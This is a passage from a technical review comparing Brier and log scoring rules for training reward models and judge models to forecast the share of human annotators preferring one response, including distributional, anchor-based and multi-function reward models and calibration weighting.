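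Standard GRPO also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues left out this step because it makes the size of the update depend on which forecasts the model happened to sample, instead of on the scoring rule alone. For example, if p* is 0.7 and a group contains the forecasts 0.7 and 0.8, the Brier score without the division favours 0.7 by 0.01 on average. With the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The annotator prefers A 70% of the time, and 0.8 is the better forecast in those cases, so it receives +0.4 on average. Training then pushes the model towards certainty even though the underlying score is proper. The same happens in larger groups when the forecasts are close together.

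### Judge models trained on ten votes or one

Li and colleagues compared the two scores as rewards for judge models, using the open language models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model read a question and two responses and wrote the probability that the second response was better.

For the 5,000 items with ten votes each, the researchers trained the model to write the vote share, using the ordinary loss for text. For the 50,000 items with one vote each, they used GRPO. The Brier reward was 1 − (q − y)², and the log reward was y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q), where y is the vote, coded as 0 or 1, and q is the model's probability that y = 1. In the log reward, q was clipped to [ε, 1 − ε]. If the software couldn't find a probability in the answer, the model received the lowest possible reward, which was 0 for the Brier score and log ε for the log score.

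A judge model may write a different number each time it sees the same item, so the proof that these rewards are proper has to account for this variation. For the Brier reward, the expected excess loss is (average forecast − p*)² plus the variance of the forecasts. A model that writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half has an expected loss 0.01 higher than one that always writes 0.7. The best judge model always writes a readable number and gives the same one each time for a given item.

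The researchers tested the models on 1,000 other items with ten votes each. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the forecast and the vote share:

| Method | Gemma MSE | Gemma ECE | Qwen MSE | Qwen ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.1162 | 0.1285 | 0.1775 | 0.2102 |
| Temperature scaling only | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 0.1173 | 0.1529 |
| Supervised, ten votes per item | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 0.1143 | 0.1341 |
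| Brier reward, one vote per item | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 0.0893 | 0.1015 |
| Log reward, one vote per item | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 0.1192 | 0.1472 |

The first row uses the probabilities that the untrained model gave to the answers "A" and "B". Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on separate data. This raises or lowers the confidence of all its forecasts without changing which response gets the higher probability.

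The Brier reward gave the lowest MSE on both models. Li and colleagues suggest that the log score's heavy penalties for confident errors made training less stable, but they didn't test this explanation. They report one figure per method, without repeated runs. They also don't say whether their version of GRPO kept the division by the standard deviation. If it did, training would have encouraged overconfidence under both scores.

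The improvements are also smaller than the ranking suggests. An MSE of 0.0764 corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage points, compared with 31 for the log reward. Noise in the ten-vote shares accounts for some of that error, but not most of it. On both models, temperature scaling had a lower MSE than training with the log reward, even though it fits only one number.

Temperature scaling also had the lowest ECE on Gemma, but that result deserves little weight because the researchers calculated ECE against the majority verdict. Baan and colleagues showed that even perfect forecasts of the vote shares can do badly on this measure.

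A judge model's forecast can also depend on the order of the two responses. Swapping them should turn a forecast of 0.7 into 0.3, which an ordinary reward model guarantees because it subtracts one response's score from the other's. A judge model may instead favour whichever response comes second. On Gemma, the sum of the forecasts for the two orders differed from 1 by an average of 0.19 before training, 0.12 after training with the log reward, and 0.10 after training with the Brier reward.

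The study can't show whether either score helps a model learn human disagreement, because all of these votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google language model. For each vote, the researchers told it to judge from one of seven points of view, choosing an "everyday user" four times as often as any of the other six. One of those six favoured concise answers and another favoured depth and nuance, so some of the disagreement over length came from the prompts. In this experiment, p* describes how one language model responds to seven instructions.

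Two tests used human votes. On 1,000 items from PandaLM, a dataset with three annotators per item, Gemma matched the majority verdict on 73.2% after training with the Brier reward and 73.6% with the log reward. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, the trained judges predicted one model's overall win rate more accurately than the untrained ones. Neither test compared the forecast for an individual pair with its human vote share.

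Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on many items with one vote each. However, the supervised model had a disadvantage unrelated to the number of votes, because the ordinary text loss doesn't account for 0.6 being closer to 0.7 than 0.1 is. An additional experiment on Qwen removed this difference by using the Brier reward on both sets of items. The reward worked less well on the 5,000 items with ten votes each than on the 50,000 items with one vote each. This supports their conclusion, though a single pass through the larger set also contains ten times as many items to learn from.

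### When a Brier-trained model saturates

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the log score performed better, using a training method closer to that of an ordinary reward model. The researchers call the method post-rationale distribution optimisation. The model first writes a short rationale. The researchers then read off the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, score them against the correct answer, and send the gradient back through those probabilities. The rationale earns no reward, and a penalty keeps it close to what the original model would have written.

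One comparison of the Brier and log scores used two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and two tasks. One task was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. In the other, the model judged whether a proposed answer to a school mathematics problem was correct. Both tasks have answer keys, so the best forecast is always 0 or 1, and the comparison tests how well each score handles questions the model can't yet resolve.

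In three of the four combinations, neither score was significantly better on the study's main measures. The exception was the 1.7-billion-parameter model checking mathematics. Training it on the log score gave even a better Brier score than training it on the Brier score, by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 2. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably when it was trained on the log score.

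The Brier-trained model had saturated on this task, giving a probability of at least 0.99 to 92% of its wrong answers. The Brier gradient almost vanishes at such probabilities. More than nine in ten of its answers were correct, so most of the training also pushed it towards certainty. When the researchers removed the penalty on changes to the reasoning, the share of wrong answers given at least 0.99 fell to 31%, so the Brier score wasn't the only cause.

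The Brier score doesn't always lead to saturation, even when a model starts out overconfident. Before training, the same model needed a temperature of 11.1 on MMLU-Pro, which means its raw outputs were about eleven times too large. After 400 steps with the Brier score, it needed a temperature of 1.4, and training with the log score gave about the same result. The model got most of those questions wrong at first, so overconfidence raised its loss throughout the training set. A reward model trained on mostly clear preferences, with a few contested pairs, may be more like the mathematics task.

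The study also tested a score that isn't proper, a rescaled version of the probability given to the correct answer. As with the reward in the necklace example, a model does best on it by being certain. On MMLU-Pro, the smaller model needed a temperature of 8.6 after training on this score and only 1.5 after training on the Brier score. Both scores supply a gradient through the same probabilities, which suggests that propriety caused the difference.

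Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment using human disagreement. They took 1,000 training items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 annotators per item, and drew a single annotator's label each time the model saw an item. The model wrote several pieces of reasoning about each item, and the experiment compared applying the Brier score to the forecast after each piece with applying it only to the average forecast. It did not compare the Brier score with the log score.

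Scoring the average does not penalize a model for scattering its individual forecasts. If p* is 0.7, a model could forecast 1 after 70% of its attempts and 0 after the rest, and the average would be perfect. But a user who sees only one attempt would get a forecast whose expected Brier score is 0.21 worse than that of a steady 0.7. Training on the average did produce more scattered forecasts. The distance between a single forecast and the human distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.33, compared with 0.07 when the researchers scored each forecast separately. Temperature scaling reduced the gap between the methods from 0.26 to 0.04, so general overconfidence accounted for much of it.

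The result gives developers a reason to score every forecast separately when they train a judge model. It also shows that a small model trained on single human votes can give forecasts close to the vote shares among 100 annotators.

### Five scoring rules on news events

Turtel and colleagues trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion parameters, to forecast news events. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions, such as whether two countries would sign a ceasefire by a given date, and tested it on 965 more. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software built the dataset.

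They rewarded the model with one of five strictly proper scores in each run and kept the training data and settings the same. Besides the Brier and log scores, they tried the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and two members of the beta family. A beta score lets the developer choose the weight that multiplies (q − p*) in the slope. A constant weight gives the Brier score, up to a scale factor.

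One of these, Beta(8,8), concentrates its weight around 0.5, which might seem ideal for contested items. Its weight at 0.5 is about 1,300 times its weight at 0.9, however, so a model earns almost nothing for improving a forecast that is already near either end. It did worst of the five:

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
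| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 0.5 | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |

Each row comes from a single training run, and in these runs the Brier and log rewards each gave the best result on their own score. Turtel and colleagues then trained three models with each of these two rewards, using different random seeds, and the pattern disappeared. On average, the log-trained models did better on both the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the log score (0.5126 against 0.5242), and they had a lower ECE (0.043 against 0.066).

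The researchers used a statistical model to divide the errors into bias, noise and missing information. The Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained ones had less bias and noise. This difference persisted across the three seeds and could matter for judge models, because averaging several forecasts removes noise but can't add information. In the first set of runs, taking the median of five forecasts per question improved the Brier-trained model's score to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's to 0.1627.

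News events happen only once, so nobody can compare these forecasts with a true probability the way a developer can compare a reward model's forecast with a vote share. But the study weakens the case against the log reward, because a clipped version of it trained a large model without apparent instability.

### Which score suits which model

The log score is the better default for an ordinary reward model that learns directly from votes. The developer can keep the Bradley-Terry loss and only has to replace the majority verdicts with individual votes or soft labels. The log score is especially useful for correcting a model that has already learned large margins from majority verdicts, because the Brier gradient would be weakest on the pairs that most need correction. This recommendation rests mainly on the gradients and on one result from a small model that checks mathematics. None of the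 three studies trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on human vote shares.

The Brier score is more attractive when stray votes are common, or when accuracy on contested pairs matters more than telling 95% agreement from 99%. A developer who uses it should start from a model with moderate margins and track how many forecasts exceed 0.99 on pairs where annotators disagreed. If that number stays high after the loss stops falling, the model has probably saturated.

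For a judge model trained with reinforcement learning, the Brier reward is the safer choice because a single vote can't produce an extreme reward. The log reward needs clipping, and it can make training collapse when developers combine it with a reward for correct answers. Used alone, the log reward may work just as well. Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for the Brier reward in single runs. But across three seeds, Turtel and colleagues found that the average Brier scores for the two rewards differed by only 0.0011, while the three Brier-trained models differed from each other by up to 0.0047.

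## Giving the model a way to express disagreement

A proper score encourages a reward model to forecast p*, but the model can only forecast what its output can represent. Researchers have tried five kinds of output: one score per response, a stated probability for each pair, a mean and a variance, a distribution over score levels, and a set of several reward functions. The richer outputs can express more kinds of disagreement, but they need more information than a plain vote supplies.

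### One number for a response or a pair

A Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score and forecasts the sigmoid of the margin between two scores. It can forecast any probability between 0 and 1 for a single pair, including a seven-to-three split, but it can't always fit several pairs that share responses. Suppose the necklace question has three answers: a clear one, a muddled one, and a poem that some people love and others can't stand. Suppose also that 54% of people prefer the clear answer to the poem, 54% prefer the poem to the muddled answer, and 92% prefer the clear answer to the muddled one. A probability of 54% requires a margin of 0.16, so the margin between the clear and muddled answers must be 0.32. That gives a forecast of 58% instead of 92%, so no set of scores fits all three pairs.

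*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition. Scores can reproduce the vote shares exactly if and only if the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), add up to zero around every cycle of responses. They add up to −2.1 around the cycle from the clear answer to the poem, to the muddled answer and back. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good reward. The paper notes that a set of scores can perfectly fit a habitual preference for concise answers, even where that habit outweighs what annotators would prefer if they paid attention.

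A margin near zero is also ambiguous. Annotators who have to choose will split about evenly if two answers are almost identical, but also if the answers are very different and people are firmly divided. The model forecasts 0.5 in both cases, although in the first the policy can give either answer and in the second it might do better to ask the user.

A judge model that outputs a probability evaluates each pair as a whole, so its forecasts don't have to add up around a cycle. But a forecast of 0.5 is just as ambiguous when it comes from a judge. The judge also produces no score for a single response, and comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 judgements.

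### What a vote leaves out

Some of this ambiguity is already in the data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study anonymous votes from annotators who must choose one of two responses. Assuming that people with no preference choose by a fair coin flip, they prove that the votes determine p* and nothing else about the disagreement. An even split could come from a population divided into two firm camps, from people who all waver, or from people who all have no preference. A 70% share for A could come from a population in which 40% prefer A, 60% have no preference and nobody prefers B.

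A reward model trained only on anonymous forced choices can't learn to distinguish indifferent annotators from divided ones, whatever it outputs. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the proofs, but this impossibility result doesn't depend on the experiments. Two changes to data collection remove the ambiguity. Annotators can be allowed to abstain or declare a tie, which directly measures how many have no preference. The same person can also be asked twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues also propose. If p* is 0.7, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time. If one annotator changes her own answer 10% of the time on average, the remaining 32 points come from lasting differences between people.

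MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also contain ties and strengths of preference, but a Bradley-Terry model trained on the winners makes no use of this information.

### Why the log score didn't pick out the contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry loss to every individual vote. This loss is a log score, so its expected value on each pair is lowest when the model predicts p*. In theory, the model should have learned smaller margins where annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, however, its average confidence was almost the same on contested pairs (0.663) as on pairs where annotators agreed (0.669), and it was higher (0.690) where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

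The model trained on individual votes could express low confidence, averaging 0.58 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Its average confidence across all pairs was close to the share of individual votes that its favoured response matched, which was 64.8%. The model trained on majority verdicts matched 66.3% of votes but had an average confidence of nearly 0.8. Training on individual votes therefore corrected most of the overconfidence, as a proper scoring rule should, but did not teach the model which pairs were contested.

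One likely reason is that learning this would barely lower the loss. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better response on half of the pairs, and 80% do on the other half. A model that forecasts 0.7 for every pair has an expected log score of 0.611, while one that forecasts every pair perfectly has 0.587, a 4% improvement. Propriety guarantees that the perfect forecasts have a better expected score, but the difference is too small to stand out from the noise of four votes per pair. Zhang and colleagues also kept the version of each model that performed best during training, which may have come before the model learned such a small improvement.

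The model's structure is another possible cause. A Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately. Suppose annotators disagree about length, so that the share who prefer the better-written response falls towards one half as the difference in length grows. The model has no way to shrink the margin between the scores accordingly. If it ignores length, a given difference in writing quality produces the same margin however much the lengths differ.

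### A mean and a variance

The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that opinions of a response vary, but it gives every response the same amount of variation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, prove that it is a special case of a wider class of models that predict a distribution of quality for each response. A common choice is a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then:

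P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Giving each answer its own standard deviation lets the model make the required forecasts. The clear answer could have a mean of 1, the muddled one 0 and the poem 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the two plain answers and 5 for the poem. The model then forecasts a 54% chance that the clear answer beats the poem, a 54% chance that the poem beats the muddled answer, and a 92% chance that the clear answer beats the muddled one.

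*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed models of this kind to deal with hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' judgements but isn't in the model's input, such as who the annotator is. One of its results, as summarised in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), is that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training in effect ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins. Borda count ignores how much people care, so a response that 60% of people slightly prefer to the alternative still wins even if it seriously harms the other 40%. *Distributional Preference Learning* suggests using the predicted distribution to detect hidden context and to avoid responses with a high risk of a bad outcome, but it leaves open when the method recovers the true distribution.

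Zhang and colleagues trained a version that learns from the strength of preferences as well as their direction. It treats the difference between two responses' rewards as normal, with this variance:

s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ s(A)s(B)

The correlation ρ, which they used only in training, increases with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. For two pairs with equal means, the model can now distinguish indifference from division:

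| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

Training minimised the KL divergence between these probabilities and the annotators' labels, which is again a log score. For stability, the researchers added 0.05 to the predicted probability of every label and rescaled the results to sum to 1. The score is then proper only for the adjusted probabilities. With five labels, an adjusted forecast of 0.7 corresponds to an original forecast of 0.825, so a developer who reads the original probabilities would get overconfident forecasts.

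To measure how well each model detects contested pairs, they used the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with significant preferences on both sides ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. For Bradley-Terry models, a smaller margin counted as more contested. For mean-variance models, the ranking combined the gap between the means with the two standard deviations, using a weight tuned on 500 other pairs. The table also includes a classifier that predicts the scores from 1 to 5 that annotators give each response:

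| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, individual votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, preference strengths | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-level classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

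Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 over standard reward models, which matches the best distributional model on either dataset. MultiPref has 500 test pairs, about one in nine of them strongly contested, so the standard error of an AUROC on it is roughly 0.04. The AUROC of 0.615 is therefore clearly better than chance, while the Bradley-Terry results are consistent with guessing. If ties counted among the pairs that were not strongly contested, their small margins would also have lowered the Bradley-Terry figures.

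Having the model output a variance as well as a mean wasn't enough on its own. The mean-variance model trained only on winners, with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss, improved the AUROC but predicted votes much less accurately. Adding preference strengths and the correlation restored the accuracy on both datasets and raised the AUROC on MultiPref. Even so, an AUROC of 0.615 means that the model ranks a strongly contested pair below a less contested one nearly four times in ten.

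### Why votes don't determine the variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that when a mean-variance model is trained on votes alone, its means and variances are not identified, meaning that different values can produce the same forecasts. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number scales the formula's numerator and denominator equally, so no forecast changes. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the forecasts unchanged. A proper score depends only on the forecasts, so it can't favour one of these versions over another.

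This matters if the developer wants to use the variance itself, for example to penalise divisive responses, but not if she only wants p*, which is the same in every version. The ambiguity is greater when a response appears in only one pair, because the votes then determine only the ratio of the mean difference to the combined spread. A 70% share could reflect a small difference with little spread or a large difference with a lot of spread. The fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 in Zhang and colleagues' model reduce this problem, which may partly explain why preference strengths helped.

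Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two additional labels per response, called anchors. These record whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁

For the necklace pair, let the thresholds be τ₁ = 0 for "acceptable" and τ₂ = 1 for "good". Suppose 93% of people find the short answer at least acceptable and 69% find it good, while the figures for the long answer are 57% and 37%.

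| | z₁ | z₂ | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.48 | 0.50 | 1/0.98 = 1.02 | 1.02 × 1.48 = 1.51 |
| Long answer | 0.18 | −0.33 | 1/0.51 = 1.96 | 1.96 × 0.18 = 0.35 |

The difference in means is 1.16 and the combined standard deviation is √(1.02² + 1.96²) = 2.21, so the model forecasts a Φ(0.52), or 70%, chance that the short answer is preferred. It also shows that opinions of the long answer vary about twice as much as opinions of the short one. Doubling both means and both standard deviations would leave the 70% unchanged, but it would raise the implied share of people who find the short answer good from 69% to 84%, so the anchors rule it out.

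In training, the researchers add the log score on the anchor labels to the log score on the soft labels. They prove that the estimated means and variances converge to the true ones, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets. The proof assumes that an anchor label comes from the same distribution of opinions as the votes. But in the experiments, the anchors came from other models, either the existing reward model Skywork or the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used as judges. The researchers turned each response's score from one of these models into a low, middle or high label. Such a label contains no information about how much people differ, so the variance it helps determine may partly reflect how hard the other model's score is to predict.

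The following results are for reward models with 3 billion parameters. RewardBench consists of pairs in which one response is supposed to be clearly better, and PPE-P uses human preferences:

| Model | Training data | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | MultiPref | 71.7% | 0.209 | 0.236 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | MultiPref | 75.9% | 0.194 | 0.295 |
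| Mean and variance | MultiPref | 73.2% | 0.201 | 0.242 |
| Two anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MultiPref | 80.4% | 0.167 | 0.239 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 0.169 | 0.267 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | HelpSteer3 | 77.7% | 0.178 | 0.285 |
| Mean and variance | HelpSteer3 | 78.7% | 0.168 | 0.264 |
| Two anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | HelpSteer3 | 83.8% | 0.141 | 0.246 |

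The anchors clearly helped on RewardBench, and models with half as many anchors still beat nearly all the alternatives. But the other reward models had no access to the extra labels, so learning a stronger model's labels for each response may account for much of the gain. A Bradley-Terry model also trained on those labels would be a fairer comparison.

On PPE-P, the benefit is much smaller. Forecasting 0.5 for every pair gives a Brier score of 0.25, and several models did worse. After training on MultiPref, the plain Bradley-Terry model with soft labels scored slightly better than the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors. Replacing majority verdicts with soft labels improved the Bradley-Terry model's score by 0.059, far more than any change of output did. Neither benchmark compares forecasts with the share of votes on each pair, so the results don't show whether the anchors help a model learn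 p*.

### A distribution over score levels

A normal distribution has a single peak, which suits the poem badly if most people would score it either 1 or 5. A model can instead predict the probability π_k that an annotator gives a response each score k. If one assumes that the scores of the two responses are independent and splits ties evenly, the preference probability is:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ π_j(A) π_k(B) over all j > k, plus ½ Σ π_k(A) π_k(B)

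Zhang and colleagues' five-level classifier is a model of this type. It treats a response as divisive if it predicts that annotators would give both 1s and 5s, and it detected strongly contested pairs on HelpSteer2 better than the mean-variance models did.

The independence assumption can produce large errors. Suppose half of annotators score A 5 and B 4, and the other half, who are stricter, score A 2 and B 1. Everyone prefers A, but the formula gives only a 75% probability that an annotator prefers A, because it also compares a strict annotator's score for A with a generous annotator's score for B. The model would predict disagreement about the pair when annotators only disagree about how to use the scale. A mean-variance model that assumes independence has the same problem.

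Wang and colleagues avoid fixed levels by using a diffusion model, a kind of model best known for generating images. An 8-billion-parameter language model, whose weights stay fixed, first encodes the prompt and response. A small network then starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps to produce a reward. Repeating this 32 times with fresh noise gives 32 rewards, which can form any number of clusters. The preference probability is the share of comparisons in which a reward drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The researchers trained the main version on 569,000 rated examples covering 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence.

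To test whether the spread of rewards matches human disagreement, the researchers compared it with the repeated ratings in HelpSteer2. They measured three distances, for which lower is better. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance, in points on the rating scale, that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and the L1 distance adds up the differences in probability at each level. The baseline here uses the overall distribution of ratings for every response:

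| Attribute | Method | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same distribution for every response | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same distribution for every response | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model was closer to the human ratings on all three measures for helpfulness, but only on the Wasserstein distance for correctness. The match was loose even for helpfulness, where an L1 distance of 0.907 means that about 45% of the probability was at the wrong rating level. Some of that is noise from having only a few ratings per response.

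The diffusion model produced separate clusters of rewards for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. It therefore responds to disagreement, but it also often predicts disagreement where people nearly agreed. One possible cause is guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt and response on each denoising step. Wang and colleagues used strong guidance, so the rewards don't exactly follow the distribution the model learned in training.

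The other baselines in this test were a single normal distribution for all responses and a point prediction. The test included no mean-variance model or five-level classifier, so it doesn't show that the diffusion output captures disagreement better than those simpler alternatives.

### A set of reward functions

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with several reward functions, each of which ranks responses in its own way. If function j has weight α_j and the weights add up to 1, the forecast is the total weight of the functions that prefer A:

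P(A preferred to B) = Σ α_j × [1 if r_j(A) > r_j(B), otherwise 0]

A set containing one function that scores the poem high and another that scores it low can express a nearly even split on the poem, while both score the clear answer above the muddled one. The researchers call a set ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between its forecast and p* is at most ε. This average is the average excess Brier score. Unlike ordinary calibration error, it is low only if the forecasts are close to p* on most individual pairs.

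A small set is enough in principle. If we draw k annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k, the forecast is a vote among k people, with a variance of at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the average squared error is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of size proportional to 1/ε always exists. But they also show that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of p*, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

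They also prove that a developer can remove functions with extreme views without losing much calibration. An extreme function disagrees with annotators far more often than the best single function does (at least several times as often, in the useful cases). This guarantee is weak on heavily contested data. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best single function disagrees with about 37% of votes. No function can disagree three times as often, because that would exceed 100%.

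In practice, they train the functions one after another. They fit the first to the soft labels with a Brier score, and each later one to the remaining errors. After each addition, they adjust all the weights to minimise the squared error. They trained eight functions this way on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Three of the datasets contain human votes, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, uses scores from other models.

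With only two to four functions, the sets had a lower squared error on new prompts than any single function that picks a winner for every pair. Such a function is easy to beat at forecasting because it in effect forecasts 0 or 1. If p* is 0.7, its squared error is at least 0.09, while a forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.04. A Bradley-Terry model with soft labels can forecast 0.7 exactly, so beating a single winner-picking function doesn't show that a set predicts p* better than an ordinary reward model. The comparison is more relevant to Halpern and colleagues' main purpose of training a separate policy on each function. The functions ranked responses differently from one another, and differed least on Reddit TL;DR, a small dataset of summaries.

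Sets of reward functions also can't match every pattern of disagreement. Each function ranks responses consistently, so it can satisfy at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The set's forecasts for the three preferences therefore can't add up to more than 2. If each preference gets 70% of the votes, the shares add up to 2.1, so no set can match them.

Pairwise comparisons are also weak evidence of how people would choose among three or more responses, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the favourite of a third of people. A set of reward functions that matches either population would be perfectly calibrated on pairs. A system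 that picks a function at random and returns the response it scores highest would never return B if the set matched the first population, but would return B a third of the time if it matched the second.

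## Weighting the calibration term and mixing the data

Developers often train a reward model on two objectives at once. They may keep the ordinary loss on majority verdicts, because they will judge the model by how often it picks the majority's choice, and add a Brier or log score on the votes to correct its confidence. This added calibration term is multiplied by the calibration weight, λ. The choice of training pairs also weights the loss, since a pair that appears twice in the data counts twice.

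### When the weight matters

If both terms are proper scores for the same p*, their weighted sum is also lowest at q = p*, so λ doesn't affect the best forecast. Fang and colleagues add a log score on anchor labels to their loss. This also leaves the best forecast unchanged if the labels reflect the same people's opinions as the votes.

When a model can't reach p* on every pair, λ affects how its errors are spread across the pairs. For example, in the necklace question, the clear answer got 54% of votes against the poem, the poem got 54% against the muddled answer, and the clear answer got 92% against the muddled one. No Bradley-Terry scores fit all three shares. If the pairs count equally, the log score leads to forecasts of 66%, 66% and 80%, and the Brier score to 65%, 65% and 78%. A weighted sum of the two scores gives forecasts in between, so λ hardly matters here. It can matter more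 when training is short, because the Brier score corrects saturated forecasts slowly.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found larger differences between proper scores in practice. They trained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to answer questions and state their confidence, using several rewards whose optimum is the true probability of being right. Some of these rewards penalise overconfidence less than equal underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models trained with rewards that penalise overconfidence less tended to end up more overconfident, although a fully trained model with unlimited capacity would make the same forecasts under every reward.

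### A majority verdict plus a soft label

The weight has its greatest effect when the two terms have different optima. Suppose a large panel has judged the necklace pair and 70% prefer A. The majority verdict is A, and the loss on it, −log q, is lowest at q = 1. The developer adds a calibration term that is lowest at 0.7. With the Brier score, leaving out a constant, the total is:

loss = −log q + λ(q − 0.7)²

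Its slope is −1/q + 2λ(q − 0.7), which at q = 1 equals −1 + 0.6λ. While this is negative, the loss is still falling when the forecast reaches 1, so the best forecast remains certainty until λ passes 1/0.6, or 1.67. Beyond that point the optimum is:

q = [0.7 + √(0.49 + 2/λ)] / 2

With the log score as the calibration term, the total is −log q − λ[0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)], and the optimum is:

q = (1 + 0.7λ) / (1 + λ)

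This is simply the average of 1 and 0.7, with weights 1 and λ. The table gives the best forecasts for this pair and for one where 90% prefer A:

| λ | Brier term, p* = 0.7 | Log term, p* = 0.7 | Brier term, p* = 0.9 | Log term, p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A Brier term weighted equally with the main loss (λ = 1) leaves the best forecast at certainty on both pairs. It starts to have an effect only when λ passes 1/(2(1 − p*)), which rises from 1.25 when p* is 0.6 to 5 when p* is 0.9. A log term has some effect at any positive weight, because its penalty at certainty is infinite. A value of λ that works for one score therefore can't be assumed to work for the other.

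Even a well-chosen λ leaves a gap in the forecasts around 0.5. With the log term and λ = 5, the best forecast is 0.59 for a pair with p* = 0.51 and 0.41 for a pair with p* = 0.49, because the majority verdict flips between them. A model that makes the best forecasts would therefore never give a value from 0.42 to 0.58, even though the most evenly contested pairs belong in that range.

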